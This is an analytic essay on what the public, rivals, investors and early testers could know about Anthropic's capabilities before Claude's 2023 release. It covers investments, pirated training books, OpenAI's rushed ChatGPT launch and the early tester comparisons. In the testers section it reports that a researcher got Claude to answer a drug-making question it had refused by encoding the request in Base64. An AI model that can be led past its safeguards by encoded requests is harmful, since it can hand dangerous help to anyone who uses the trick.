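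Google's announcement did not mention that Google had also bought part of Anthropic. The public learned of the investment from the Financial Times, which Weights & Biases' *Google Partners With Anthropic* (6 February) cites for a figure of $300 million. According to Confino's Fortune article *What is Anthropic?* (2023), the money had arrived at the end of 2022 without any press coverage. *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF* (Meyer, 2023), also in Fortune, gives Google's reported stake as 10%.

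These two figures do not fit together very well. If $300 million bought 10%, the whole company was worth $3 billion, which is less than the $3.6 billion to $3.9 billion that investors had apparently accepted in April 2022. Forge's share records, which seem to combine Google's investment with the Series B, suggest a different sum. If everything beyond the announced $580 million was Google's, its stake at Forge's valuation was

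$401.5 million ÷ $4.02 billion ≈ 10%.

At the same valuation, $300 million would have bought only about 7.5%, so the real investment may have been nearer $400 million, or Google may have paid in stages. The Wall Street Journal, which the FTC cites, put Google's investment before October 2023 at $550 million. The CMA found that Google had bought shares several times and had also made loans that could convert into shares, so accurate reports from different months could give different totals.

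#### A letter from October 2022

Google and Anthropic signed the first version of a side letter, a document that adds terms to a main contract, in October 2022, according to a CMA decision. This is the best evidence of when the two companies reached an agreement. The CMA had examined whether Google had gained enough influence over Anthropic for the deal to count as a merger, and decided on 19 November 2024 that Google had not. It published the full decision, which mentions the side letter, on 24 December.

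Google and Anthropic had therefore settled at least some terms before FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The October date makes it much less likely that Google invested in response to ChatGPT. A newspaper reader in February 2023 could easily have assumed that it did, especially as Microsoft had extended its partnership with OpenAI less than two weeks earlier. Google had trained PaLM and was in a good position to judge another developer, so its early interest is better evidence of Anthropic's capability than an investment made in the rush of early 2023 would be.

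Nothing published about the letter shows that Google's staff had tried an Anthropic model by October 2022. The CMA did not publish the letter itself, and the two companies revised it as late as August 2024. Its known contents include a right for Google to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on important business matters, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and the first version may have been different.

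The CMA first heard of the rights in the letter on 18 April 2024, during a separate inquiry into Amazon's investment. This was eighteen months after the letter was written, even though the CMA had legal powers to demand documents. The timing was disputed because the CMA normally has four months to act once a deal is complete and the important facts are public. The law firm Weil objected that the press had widely reported Google's cloud agreement and investments in 2023, and that the letter's contents did not seem important. The objection may be right under merger law, but the letter's date is more informative about Anthropic's history than anything in the original announcements.

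#### What a cloud company's money is worth as evidence

The FTC studied Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic alongside Microsoft's with OpenAI. In January 2024 it ordered the five companies to hand over documents, and it published its findings a year later. It found that developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's own cloud services, which it calls "circular spending". Press reports put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $3 billion or more, but this was after the much larger investments of 2023.

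Circular spending makes such an investment a weaker signal of a good model. An ordinary investor who backs a bad company loses the money, whereas a cloud company gets some of it back as sales and keeps the machines. One of the cloud companies wrote in an internal document that it could rent the hardware to someone else or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. The FTC withheld the company's name, so the document may not be Google's. The 2022 investment may also have had different terms from later ones.

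The FTC also found that some partners got discounts much larger than certain advertised ones. An outsider who estimated Anthropic's computing power by dividing its funding by list prices could therefore have underestimated it. It is unknown whether Anthropic got such discounts in 2021, when it was a small start-up with less bargaining power than a partner with billions to spend. The February 2023 agreement came too late to have paid for the withheld Claude, which Anthropic had trained on computing power it rented earlier.

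### More than seven million books

There was even less public information about Anthropic's training text. Anthropic reported in a December 2021 paper that 32% of the text came from "internet books", but did not name a collection. Most readers would not have found this strange, because the GPT-3 paper had been almost as vague about its books.

The source became clearer through a lawsuit. Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for using their books without permission. On 23 June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, issued an *Order on Fair Use* (Alsup, 2025). He ruled that training language models on books was lawful but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. To reach that decision he had to set out what Anthropic had copied and when, and infoDOCKET's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training Its LLMs* (2025)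 quoted the main passage the next day:

- In January or February 2021, the co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, an online collection of 196,640 books.
- In June 2021, Mann downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis, known as LibGen.
- In July 2022, Anthropic downloaded at least two million copies from the Pirate Library Mirror.

The judge found that in each case Mann or the company knew the copies were pirated. The Books3 download is among the earliest dated evidence of work at Anthropic. Within about two months of its founding, and at least three months before the public had heard of it, Anthropic was collecting text on a scale that makes little sense except for training language models.

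#### What a reader could have calculated

The paper's figures, together with a rough idea of how long books are, would have allowed a careful reader in December 2021 to estimate the size of Anthropic's collection. The researchers trained each model on 400 billion tokens, so the books supplied

0.32 × 400 billion = 128 billion tokens.

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a novel might have 100,000 words, or about 133,000 tokens. The training text was therefore equivalent to about 960,000 novels. Books3, which anyone could download at the time, would have supplied only about 26 billion tokens, a fifth of the total. The researchers used each text only once, so they could not have made up the difference through repetition. Books3 would have been enough only if its books averaged almost 490,000 words.

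Anthropic must therefore have had another large collection of books by the end of 2021. LibGen is the obvious candidate, since Mann had downloaded it six months earlier and fewer than a fifth of its copies would have been enough. The dates alone do not prove that these books went into that model, and many LibGen files were probably duplicates, scans or books in other languages. A reader in 2021 could not have ruled out a legal source, such as a publisher's licence or a very large set of out-of-copyright books.

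Anthropic downloaded two million files from the Pirate Library Mirror in the same summer that it finished training the first Claude. Turning that many files into clean training text takes time, so the company probably wanted them for later models. At the same average length, they would have contained about 270 billion tokens, two-thirds the size of the whole training set of December 2021. Anyone who knew about the download in July 2022 could have taken it as a sign that Anthropic was planning more large training runs, at a time when its published models had stopped growing.

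None of this was strong evidence of capability. Books are useful for training because they contain long passages of edited prose, but collecting them took only a fast connection, enough disk space and a willingness to break the law, so a weak developer could have done it as easily as a strong one. According to the order, Anthropic gained quick access to text that would have been expensive to buy, which is an advantage only in resources.

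### Who could have seen the downloads

The three downloads were not equally private. Books3 was a file on a website, and normally only the site's operator can see who downloads a file. The LibGen download was less private. According to a later ruling in the case, the *Order on Class Certification*, governments were shutting down centralised pirate libraries by then, so Mann used BitTorrent to copy the books from other people who had them.

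BitTorrent downloads a file in pieces from many computers at once, so the computers have to exchange internet addresses. Anyone who joins the group sharing a file can record the others' addresses, and some firms do this for copyright holders. Strangers could therefore have seen the June 2021 download while it was happening.

Recognising the downloads as Anthropic's would have been harder. An internet address can usually be traced to a cloud company, a home broadband provider or a service that hides the user's location. An observer would have needed some way to connect that address with Anthropic, which had announced its existence only days or weeks before. LibGen also had many other users. The observer might have noticed one address taking millions of books, which few private readers would want, but would have had little reason to think of a language model.

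Exhibits that the parties filed in court later revealed details that no outside observer could have seen. According to the class certification order, for example, Mann set his program to pause if the disks filled up.

### How long disclosure took

| Event | When it happened | When the public could learn of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download of Books3 | January or February 2021 | By June 2025 | Over 4 years |
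| Anthropic becomes an AWS customer | 2021 | September 2023 | About 2 to 3 years |
| Anthropic starts working with Google | 2021 | February 2023 in part, November 2023 in full | About 2 to 3 years |
| Download from LibGen | June 2021 | By June 2025 | 4 years |
| Download from the Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | By June 2025 | Nearly 3 years |
| Clark's testimony | 29 September 2022 | Same day | None |
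| First side letter between Google and Anthropic | October 2022 | November or December 2024 | About 2 years |
| Google's investment | Late 2022 | Early February 2023 | A few months at most |
| Google's cloud agreement | Signing date not announced | 3 February 2023 | Unknown |

The dates for the books are the latest possible. The plaintiffs discussed Books3 in their complaint before the judge ruled, so a reader of court papers could have learned about it somewhat earlier.

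These facts became public when someone had a reason to disclose or investigate them, and the long delays had little to do with their importance. Amazon and Google mentioned their early dealings with Anthropic once Claude was on sale and the connection was good publicity. The side letter came out because the CMA was looking into a different investor, and the book downloads came out because three writers sued. If Anthropic had failed in 2022, Amazon would have had no reason to publicize it as a customer, the CMA would have had no merger to examine, and the writers would probably have sued another company.

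The records are harder to use as evidence, even in hindsight, because unsuccessful start-ups may have had similar cloud contracts and stores of pirated books. Those have mostly stayed private, because nobody had a reason to publish them or sue over them.

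## What rivals, investors and early testers knew before the release

A few outsiders knew more about Anthropic's models than its suppliers could have learned from billing records. By the end of 2022, some of OpenAI's staff had apparently heard about an Anthropic chatbot, at least one outsider had discussed release plans with Dario Amodei, and employees of a handful of companies were trying Claude. Nearly all the evidence of what they knew is testimony, much of it anonymous and some of it given years later.

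### Why OpenAI hurried ChatGPT

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI a year earlier and hastened ChatGPT's release. Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees (Hendrix, 2023, *The Saga at OpenAI*).

Hao's sources had worked at OpenAI, but it is unclear how many of them had heard the rumours themselves. The article also came out days after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. In her interview with Hendrix, Hao described a company split between people who wanted to sell products and people who feared what the technology might do. Anyone in the second group had a motive to present ChatGPT as rushed.

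Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which Inside Retail carried in full, gives much the same account in more detail. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered the instruction as "We got to ship this in two weeks." Reuters attributes the account to four people familiar with the matter. If they are right, the rumours brought OpenAI's chatbot forward by more than three months.

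The Reuters report appeared three and a half years after the events, and ten days after Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed to go public. A story about OpenAI panicking over Anthropic was good publicity for Anthropic at that time. But the four people knew a lot about OpenAI's internal projects, so some of them had probably worked there.

*ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints an older account, Kevin Roose's New York Times column of 3 February 2023. Three people with knowledge of OpenAI told Roose that some of its executives worried rivals might release chatbots before GPT-4 was out, and that executives also wanted user feedback to improve the new model. Roose did not name the rivals. Meta had already released a chatbot, BlenderBot, which flopped, so the worry may not have been about Anthropic alone. The column mentions Anthropic once, near the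 end, as a start-up reportedly raising $300 million.

Roose's column is the most useful of the three reports for dating the decision, and the least likely to suffer from hindsight, because he wrote it in February 2023, before Claude's release. He reported that OpenAI had been afraid of a rival, but he didn't say which one.

OpenAI executives who spoke on the record gave other explanations. Forbes reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. It changed its mind in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and programs such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a boom. "None of us were that enamored by it," OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes about the chatbot. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that executives had spent an entire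 meeting some weeks before the launch debating whether to release ChatGPT. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day* quotes him as saying that people were "not 100% sure" it was worth their time.

These explanations do not rule out Hao's. After the other tools failed, OpenAI would have had a chatbot it wasn't using, and news of a competitor would have given it a reason to release that chatbot at once. Executives also had little incentive to tell a reporter that a much smaller company had frightened them. Lightcap's long meeting fits a little awkwardly with a sudden order from Altman, though the executives may have made the decision at that meeting.

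The anonymous accounts agree on the two-week deadline and on competition as a motive, but they may not be independent, because the same people could have talked to Roose, Hao and Reuters. Rumours about Anthropic were probably one of several reasons for the hurry, but how much they mattered compared with the others is unknown.

#### What the rumours can have added

OpenAI's researchers could have learned that Anthropic was working on an assistant from Bai and colleagues, who described one in detail in April 2022 and included sample answers to OpenAI's own prompts. The new information in the November rumour was presumably that Anthropic might be about to release something. That would not have shown how good the chatbot was, but even a mediocre one might still have taken the attention OpenAI wanted if it came out first.

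OpenAI's reaction is slightly better evidence of Anthropic's capability than the rumour itself. None of the accounts suggests that Meta's BlenderBot had made OpenAI rush anything out, so OpenAI's leaders may have taken Anthropic more seriously than they took Meta. They had worked with Anthropic's founders for years and were good judges of what the founders could build. But they risked little by releasing ChatGPT, which used an old model and which some staff expected the public to find boring.

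According to Roose, staff received the order thirteen days before the launch, which makes it 17 November. Stanford had published HELM the day before, with an Anthropic model in third place for accuracy. None of the accounts mentions HELM, and the timing is probably a coincidence. Still, anyone at OpenAI who wanted to check the rumour that week could have looked up independent scores for an Anthropic model, and so could anyone else who had heard of the benchmark.

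### A claim that Claude's abilities had leaked

One commenter on an internet forum about AI risk made a stronger claim in a discussion of whether Anthropic deserved credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. The commenter asked, as if it were common knowledge, whether Claude's capabilities hadn't leaked "specifically to OpenAI employees". The commenter's best guess was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone saw or heard about a Claude demonstration and found it extremely impressive.

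The commenter gave only about a 30% probability to the guess that the demonstration affected ChatGPT, since there were many other possible explanations. The commenter gave no probability or source for the leak itself, and didn't say who gave the demonstration or when.

The other accounts also make it unlikely that a demonstration of Claude led OpenAI to develop ChatGPT. According to Roose, OpenAI already had an unreleased chatbot and only had to update it. Reuters adds that the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had been working on a chat interface. A demonstration could still have hastened the release, as the rumours apparently did.

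Another participant thought that OpenAI could have felt pressure from Anthropic even though Anthropic had shown restraint. That person ranked a developer's options by how much they speed up the field, from least to most: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors find out about, showing it off in public, and releasing it. If the rumours were accurate, Anthropic had aimed for complete secrecy but competitors had found out, so a rival knew more than the public or the government.

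According to another comment, knowing that something can be done is often most of what a competitor needs. That applies less to OpenAI in 2022, which had published its own version of the method first.

### Private conversations with Dario Amodei

In late October 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI's order to hurry, Dario Amodei discussed Anthropic's plans at some length with Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Branwen later said he had the impression that Anthropic would invest heavily in larger models, at or beyond the frontier, and use them for safety research. It would release only second-best models to the public, and catch up only after another company released something better. As he understood it, this would let Anthropic avoid driving a race while staying close enough to the frontier to be taken seriously.

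Someone who believed this in October 2022 would not have taken Anthropic's lack of a product as evidence of weakness, and would have thought its published 52-billion-parameter models a poor guide to what it had in private. But Branwen's account describes only a plan, with no demonstration or test score, and a company with disappointing models could have described the same plan to explain why it had nothing to show.

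Branwen made the conversation public only after Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, more than sixteen months later. By then others were describing a similar impression, which may have influenced how he remembered his own. Amodei had good reason to reassure people who worried about an AI race, since they included his investors and many potential recruits.

Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic's first funding round, reportedly believed after talking with Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". This account is second-hand, from people who quoted Moskovitz but didn't know when the conversation took place. One of them mentioned seeing his statement before it was removed. A later critic of Anthropic's leadership wrote that Nishad Singh, the FTX engineer who invested in the second round, had the same impression.

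#### A promise or a strategy

What Amodei had promised became contentious when Claude 3 came out, because Anthropic advertised it as better than its rivals' models. Several people who had expected the company to stay slightly behind its competitors felt misled.

Anthropic staff replied that there had never been a commitment. At a social event, some told one of the critics that staying behind might have described the company's "de facto strategic priorities at the time", but not an explicit policy. An employee who joined in 2023 wrote that colleagues had certainly talked about thinking carefully before releases, and about advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. The employee had always found it extremely clear that these were general thoughts about strategy, and had hardly heard of the supposed promise before Claude 3, despite having known the people around Anthropic since before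 it was founded.

Another forum member answered that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022. The two then discussed this privately, and the first employee rejected that account of the colleague's words. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The staff were defending their employer against a charge of bad faith, while some critics were campaigning for stricter control of AI companies and wanted to show that Anthropic's assurances were unreliable.

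A sceptic in the same debate doubted that any company would pitch investors on a deliberately inferior product. The reply was that Anthropic could have kept its best model private and still led the field, while customers used the second-best. Investors could have liked this plan if they expected the private lead to pay off eventually.

Branwen thought the first two versions of Claude fitted the policy as he understood it, because the second was still substantially weaker than GPT-4. This is weak evidence for such a policy, since a company that couldn't match GPT-4 would have released the same products.

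Whether Amodei made a promise hardly matters to what outsiders could have known in 2022, because both sides remember Anthropic people talking about strong models for research and caution about releases. Those who heard such talk at the time had a reason not to judge the company by its products. Anthropic did not describe a similar approach publicly until March 2023, in *Core Views on AI Safety*, less than a week before Claude's release.

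### Testers under embargo

The invited testers had the most direct evidence because they could question Claude themselves. Anthropic began a closed test with partners including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo in late 2022, but the testers could not publish their findings at first. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude improves on ChatGPT but still suffers from limitations* reported that an embargo on media coverage had lifted over a weekend in January 2023, and that testers were now describing Claude on Twitter.

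Riley Goodside was among the first. He wrote and studied prompts at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and builds tools for AI developers. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reproduces posts he wrote on 6 and 7 January. In one, he had Claude and ChatGPT compare themselves to a machine in a Stanisław Lem story that can make anything whose name begins with "n". Claude's answer showed more knowledge of the story. When Goodside reread one of Claude's answers, he noticed that part of it made no sense, and remarked that proofreading such text was difficult and "getting harder".

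His remark applies to early testing in general. A fluent answer about an obscure book looks impressive in a screenshot, and most readers will not check it.

TechCrunch had asked for access but not received it, so its article relied on what testers had posted. Yann Dubois, a doctoral student at Stanford, found that Claude followed instructions more closely than ChatGPT, answered a few more trivia questions correctly and sometimes admitted that it did not know. But it was wordier, worse at mathematics and weaker at programming in languages other than Python. The AI researcher Dan Elton preferred Claude's jokes. He also got around its safeguards by writing a request in Base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters. Claude then answered a question about making drugs that it had refused in English. TechCrunch concluded that Claude was "a smidge better" than ChatGPT in some areas, particularly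 humour.

### Claude against ChatGPT

Scale AI published the most thorough early comparison of Claude and ChatGPT on its blog on 17 January 2023. The testers used Claude through a Slack channel and gave both models the same tasks.

| Task | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of a seven-digit number | Close, but wrong | Wrong |
| Winner of the Super Bowl in the year Justin Bieber was born | Right, after first denying that there was a game | Wrong, named the next year's winner |
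| A riddle that takes several steps | Right | Right |
| A problem from an actuaries' exam | Right in 1 of 10 attempts | Right in 1 of 5 attempts |
| Working out the output of a short program | Right in 4 of 5 attempts | Right in 0 of 5 attempts |
| Writing a program to time two sorting methods | Correct | Wrong kind of test data, and invented timings |
| Summaries of six seasons of the television series *Lost* | Minor errors at first, later seasons largely invented | First season correct, later seasons largely invented |
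| Summary of a news article | Good, but long | Good |
| Jokes in the style of *Seinfeld* | Not entertaining | Better, after several rounds of selection |

Claude did better at recognising its limits. When the testers asked for the cube root of a 12-digit number, it declined and explained why. They also tried a trick question that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had used to show how little GPT-3 understood. ChatGPT made up names and times whenever they asked it, while Claude treated the question as silly.

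Most of these results are single attempts, which prove little about programs that can answer differently each time. The short-program task is an exception. Four of the ten attempts succeeded, and all four were ChatGPT's. If the two assistants had been equally good, the chance of that would have been

5 ÷ 210 ≈ 2.4%,

because there are 210 ways to distribute four successes among ten attempts and only five of them give ChatGPT all four. Claude was therefore probably worse at this kind of problem, although it was one small puzzle among about a dozen tasks. Dubois had also found Claude the weaker programmer.

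Scale AI's team called Claude "a serious competitor to ChatGPT" and found it better at writing and at refusing inappropriate requests, worse at code, and about equal at calculation and logic. The team sold a service for building applications on language models, so it had a commercial interest in a second supplier, and it thanked Anthropic for the access. But it also published many of Claude's failures, including the programming results, which a company trying to flatter Anthropic would have left out. Its findings are not independent of Goodside's, since he worked at Scale and the Lem question appears in both.

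#### A larger model than Stanford's

Anthropic told Scale AI that Claude was a new model, larger than the 52-billion-parameter one in its research but similar in design. This appears to be the earliest public sign that Anthropic had gone beyond 52 billion parameters, about a month before its paper on a 175-billion-parameter model. Scale AI's team took the 52-billion-parameter model to be Anthropic-LM v4-s3, which Stanford had ranked in HELM. If so, the model in HELM was smaller than the one testers were using by January. The statement doesn't show how large the withheld Claude of summer 2022 was, because Anthropic could have replaced that model in the meantime.

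The testers also found that Claude could recall material from up to 8,000 tokens of text, though not reliably. That was more text than any publicly known OpenAI model could process, but Anthropic had reported the same capacity in December 2021.

#### How high a bar ChatGPT was

The January comparisons, two months before the release, were the first public evidence that Anthropic had a finished assistant about as good as the best one available. People following the field closely could learn much more from them than from HELM.

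Claude's early testers compared it with ChatGPT. Roose's sources described ChatGPT as a stopgap built on an improved version of GPT-3 and said that GPT-4 was nearly ready by November 2022, so some people at OpenAI already considered ChatGPT old. The comparison therefore did not show that Claude was as good as the best existing assistant. Outsiders could not correct for this in January 2023 because they had no access to GPT-4 either.

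### Partner products and a waiting list

Some people could use Claude through a partner's product before Anthropic gave them direct access. gHacks' *Meet Claude*, an article about the waiting list, noted that DuckDuckGo was already using Claude to power one of its features. Such products showed publicly that other companies trusted Claude enough to offer it to customers. They were less helpful for judging Claude's ability, because the partner decides what the model may do, and answers about search results reveal little about how well it can program or hold a long conversation.

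Access remained limited after the release on 14 March. VentureBeat described the chat service as still a "private alpha" when Anthropic offered it to selected guests at a San Francisco AI meetup attended by more than 5,000 people. Tens of thousands had joined the waiting list by then, and it was unclear how many had been given access. The Decoder's report on the release relied on Scale AI's January comparison to explain how Claude measured up against ChatGPT.

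## Later accounts of the Claude model held back in 2022

The January comparisons tested Claude as it was in early 2023, so they don't show whether Anthropic already had a comparable assistant the previous summer. Nearly all the evidence on that comes from the company's own people, who began to discuss the earlier model in public only when they were about to release Claude.

### What Anthropic's people have said

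Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave the first account, a brief mention of a Claude model trained in 2022 and used for safety research. The company's motto until then had been "show, don't tell", by which it meant publishing a steady stream of safety research, but it had neither shown Claude to the public nor described it.

Four months later, *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* (Roose, 2023) gave a different reason for the delay. Roose had spent several weeks at Anthropic's offices for the New York Times before the launch of Claude 2. He reported that Anthropic had built a version of Claude months before ChatGPT and kept it back because "employees feared how it might be misused". He did not mention fear of a race as a motive.

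That motive is central to Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, which is also the source of the summer date. In Perrigo's account, Dario Amodei chose to continue internal safety testing because he worried about the consequences of a release and wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

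By February 2026 he was emphasizing the risk of an arms race. NDTV reported that he said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast that Anthropic had feared a release would start one and leave too little time to build the systems safely. He said Anthropic felt free to release its model once another company had released one. He thought that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

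| Date | Account | When the model existed | Reason for holding it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic's essay | 2022 | Safety research came first |
| July 2023 | Roose | Months before ChatGPT | Employees feared misuse |
| 2024 | Perrigo | Training finished in summer 2022 | More safety testing, and fear of a race |
| February 2026 | Amodei, reported by NDTV | Before ChatGPT | Fear of an arms race, and too little time for safety |

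Anthropic emphasised its duties as a public benefit corporation on the cover of its October 2026 prospectus. On its share-sale page, it quoted a passage from the founders' letter that is mostly about the benefits AI could bring, such as cures and economic growth. Singh, writing in the month of the listing, opened his article with the founders' fear of starting a race. He added that they had told investors of one decision "they're prepared to make all over again", presumably the decision to hold Claude back.

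After reading the prospectus closely, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The 2022 delay is the company's best-known example. A company has reason to emphasise such a sacrifice to people worried about AI, and to say less to prospective investors about its readiness to make another.

The reasons in the table are compatible, since a company can fear misuse, want more time for tests and worry about a race all at once, and different staff may have cared about different things. Singh describes a debate on Slack, the company's internal chat system, in which some employees wanted to wait because a successful Claude would push other laboratories to hurry. But the change of emphasis is a reason to doubt that the latest version accurately reflects what people thought in 2022.

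### What Anthropic has never published about the model

Anthropic has never published the withheld model's parameter count, training text, training compute or test scores. It also has not given the exact date training finished or released a conversation that it identifies as coming from that version.

The indirect evidence on size comes from early 2023, when Anthropic told Scale AI that Claude was larger than 52 billion parameters and then published experiments on a model with 175 billion. Suppose the withheld Claude was also that large and had the 850 billion tokens of the July 2022 model. Its training would have taken about 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP. On A100s at 40% of peak speed, that is

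8.9 × 10²³ ÷ (312 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 7.1 billion GPU-seconds,

or about two million GPU-hours. A thousand processors would have needed twelve weeks and two thousand would have needed six, at a cost of about $4 million. Anthropic could easily have afforded this by the spring of 2022, so even a model of that size could have been ready by the summer. The sum does not show that it was that size.

There is more testimony about quality, but it is vague. Perrigo wrote that the chatbot was "far more powerful than anything" Amodei "had seen before", and that the team was in awe of it. The co-founder Ben Mann told Roose that his first conversation with Claude had left him "blown away" by how clever and empathetic it was, but Roose did not say when that conversation took place.

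How much these accounts show depends on what these people could compare the model with. Amodei knew GPT-3 well but had not worked at OpenAI since 2020. Google had not opened PaLM to the public, so he may never have used it. The model could have been the best he had seen, far better than GPT-3 and Anthropic's own earlier assistants, without being the best in the world.

Tests in January 2023 put Claude about level with ChatGPT overall. Anthropic had had several months to improve Claude since the summer, so the withheld version was probably no better than the one tested, unless Anthropic had kept a stronger model to itself and given the testers a weaker one. An assistant close to ChatGPT's level in August 2022 would still have been ahead of anything the public could use, which makes Amodei's account of the withheld model's power believable. It would not show that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI,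 which had by then finished training the model series ChatGPT came from.

### Whether outside evidence supports the date

Amodei told Kamath that the decision was "public" and "well documented", but most of the documentation consists of statements by Anthropic. Perrigo interviewed Amodei and nine senior Anthropic employees, which is stronger evidence than a single interview but still comes from within the company. TIME disclosed that Salesforce, whose chief executive Marc Benioff owns the magazine, had invested in Anthropic. Later articles that repeat the summer date may have taken it from TIME, so they add little evidence for it.

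People outside Anthropic can confirm that Claude existed at a later date, since partner companies were testing it by the end of 2022. Rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had apparently reached OpenAI by mid-November, and the people who told reporters about them had no obvious reason to help Anthropic claim it was first. In September, an Anthropic model, which may or may not have been Claude, wrote most of the conclusion of Jack Clark's Senate testimony. Together with the assistant in the April 2022 paper, this evidence makes it very likely that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared.

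The online post *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* adds almost nothing on this point. Its title implies that it predates the March release, but testers had been describing Claude openly since January. The author later deleted most of the text.

None of this evidence shows that training ended in the summer, but that date is still probable. It fits the papers, and Anthropic had the money. Dozens of employees had also lived through the event Amodei was describing, and some of them have since left and could contradict him. Even Zarkesh, who quit Anthropic and now doubts that its existence makes the world better, believes that its founders were sincere (*A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, 2026). But he joined in October 2024, so he did not witness the events of 2022.

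Better evidence must exist, such as dated Slack messages from the debate, cloud suppliers' bills for a large computing job, and logs from the training software. The copyright case revealed how Mann had downloaded books in 2021, and a future lawsuit could reveal similar details about Claude.

### Other reasons to wait

The best support for the race explanation is that people at Anthropic were worrying about a race before they had anything to withhold, so Amodei did not invent the concern in 2024 to explain a missed opportunity. In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues wrote that prestige was drawing more developers into building large models. The recollections of Amodei's private promises are disputed, but they also describe caution about releases.

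Unfinished safety testing is harder to separate from the concern about starting a race, because Perrigo reports both as part of the same decision. The red-teaming study of September 2022 shows that the testing was real, and it continued for Claude 2, when the race had already begun. Roose found that Claude 2's release took months, partly because Anthropic's testers kept finding new ways it could be dangerous.

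The time Anthropic took to release Claude after ChatGPT also suggests that fear of a race was not the only thing holding the release back. If Anthropic had a finished product and was only waiting for another company to go first, it could have launched in December 2022, but it launched 104 days after ChatGPT. Perrigo's "some three months" puts the end of training near the end of August. If Anthropic had begun preparing a launch then and needed the same 104 days, it would have launched around 13 December, two weeks after ChatGPT. If training had ended in June, the same preparation would have allowed a launch in October.

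This is a crude test. Anthropic might have moved faster if it had wanted to be first, and after ChatGPT it no longer could be. OpenAI released its chatbot in thirteen days, but it already sold access to its models and had most of the necessary systems. Anthropic had about 50 people and no customers, so it still had work to do to turn a trained model into a public service. The delay it chose in order to avoid a race may therefore have been much shorter than the roughly six months between the end of training and the release.

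#### Could it have served the public?

Amodei did not mention a shortage of computers in the TIME profile or in NDTV's report of his 2026 interview, but it would have been an ordinary problem for a start-up. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a million people a day had each asked a 175-billion-parameter Claude for ten answers of 300 tokens. The model would have had to perform

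1,000,000 × 10 × 300 × 2 × 175 billion ≈ 1.05 × 10²¹ operations a day.

Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training models. At 10% of peak speed, generating the text would have kept about 390 A100s busy around the clock, at a cost of about $19,000 a day. If demand at the busiest hour were three times the average, Anthropic would have needed nearly 1,200 A100s, and more to process long questions.

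Anthropic had the money, but using that many processors for the public might have left fewer for research, and Anthropic would have needed people to build and run the service. Even in mid-2023, when the company had 160 employees, Roose heard staff discuss what they would do if new users overwhelmed the servers at the launch of Claude 2. A lack of capacity would explain why Anthropic did not offer Claude to everyone in 2022, but not why it offered Claude to no one. A waiting list or a small paid trial would have needed few machines, and Anthropic chose a limited release like this in 2023.

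#### Money as the reason for release

Some outsiders suspected that Anthropic had ended the delay for financial reasons. In the forum discussion *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, one participant asked why Anthropic would deploy Claude if it feared an arms race. Another recalled that the limited deployment came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, Anthropic's biggest funder, and a month before Google's investment.

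Google and Anthropic signed a side letter in October 2022, before FTX collapsed, so Anthropic was already negotiating with a new investor when it lost FTX. It had also already received FTX's money, so the collapse did not leave it without funds. The collapse may still have made later fundraising harder, and having customers would have made it easier.

Another discussion, *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, centered on whether Claude was still ahead of public models when Anthropic began deploying it. One participant had heard from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not at the very front, and thought that releasing a model better than any available to the public would break that rule. The January tests largely resolve this concern, and GPT-4 came out on the day of Claude's full release.

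Fear of a race was probably one reason for the delay, though probably not the only one. How much the delay reveals about Anthropic depends on how much the ordinary reasons contributed to it.

### The delay as a costly signal

Anyone can claim to be careful, so the claim is weak evidence. An action is stronger evidence if a careless company would lose too much by copying it. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as pledges or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. The full report, *Decoding Intentions* (2023), uses the idea to examine how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable.

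CSET distinguishes four kinds of cost:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- *Sunk costs* are priced in from the start, like a large investment in testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall in the future, as with continuing inspections.
- *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can earn them back over time, for example by building models that are easier to interpret.

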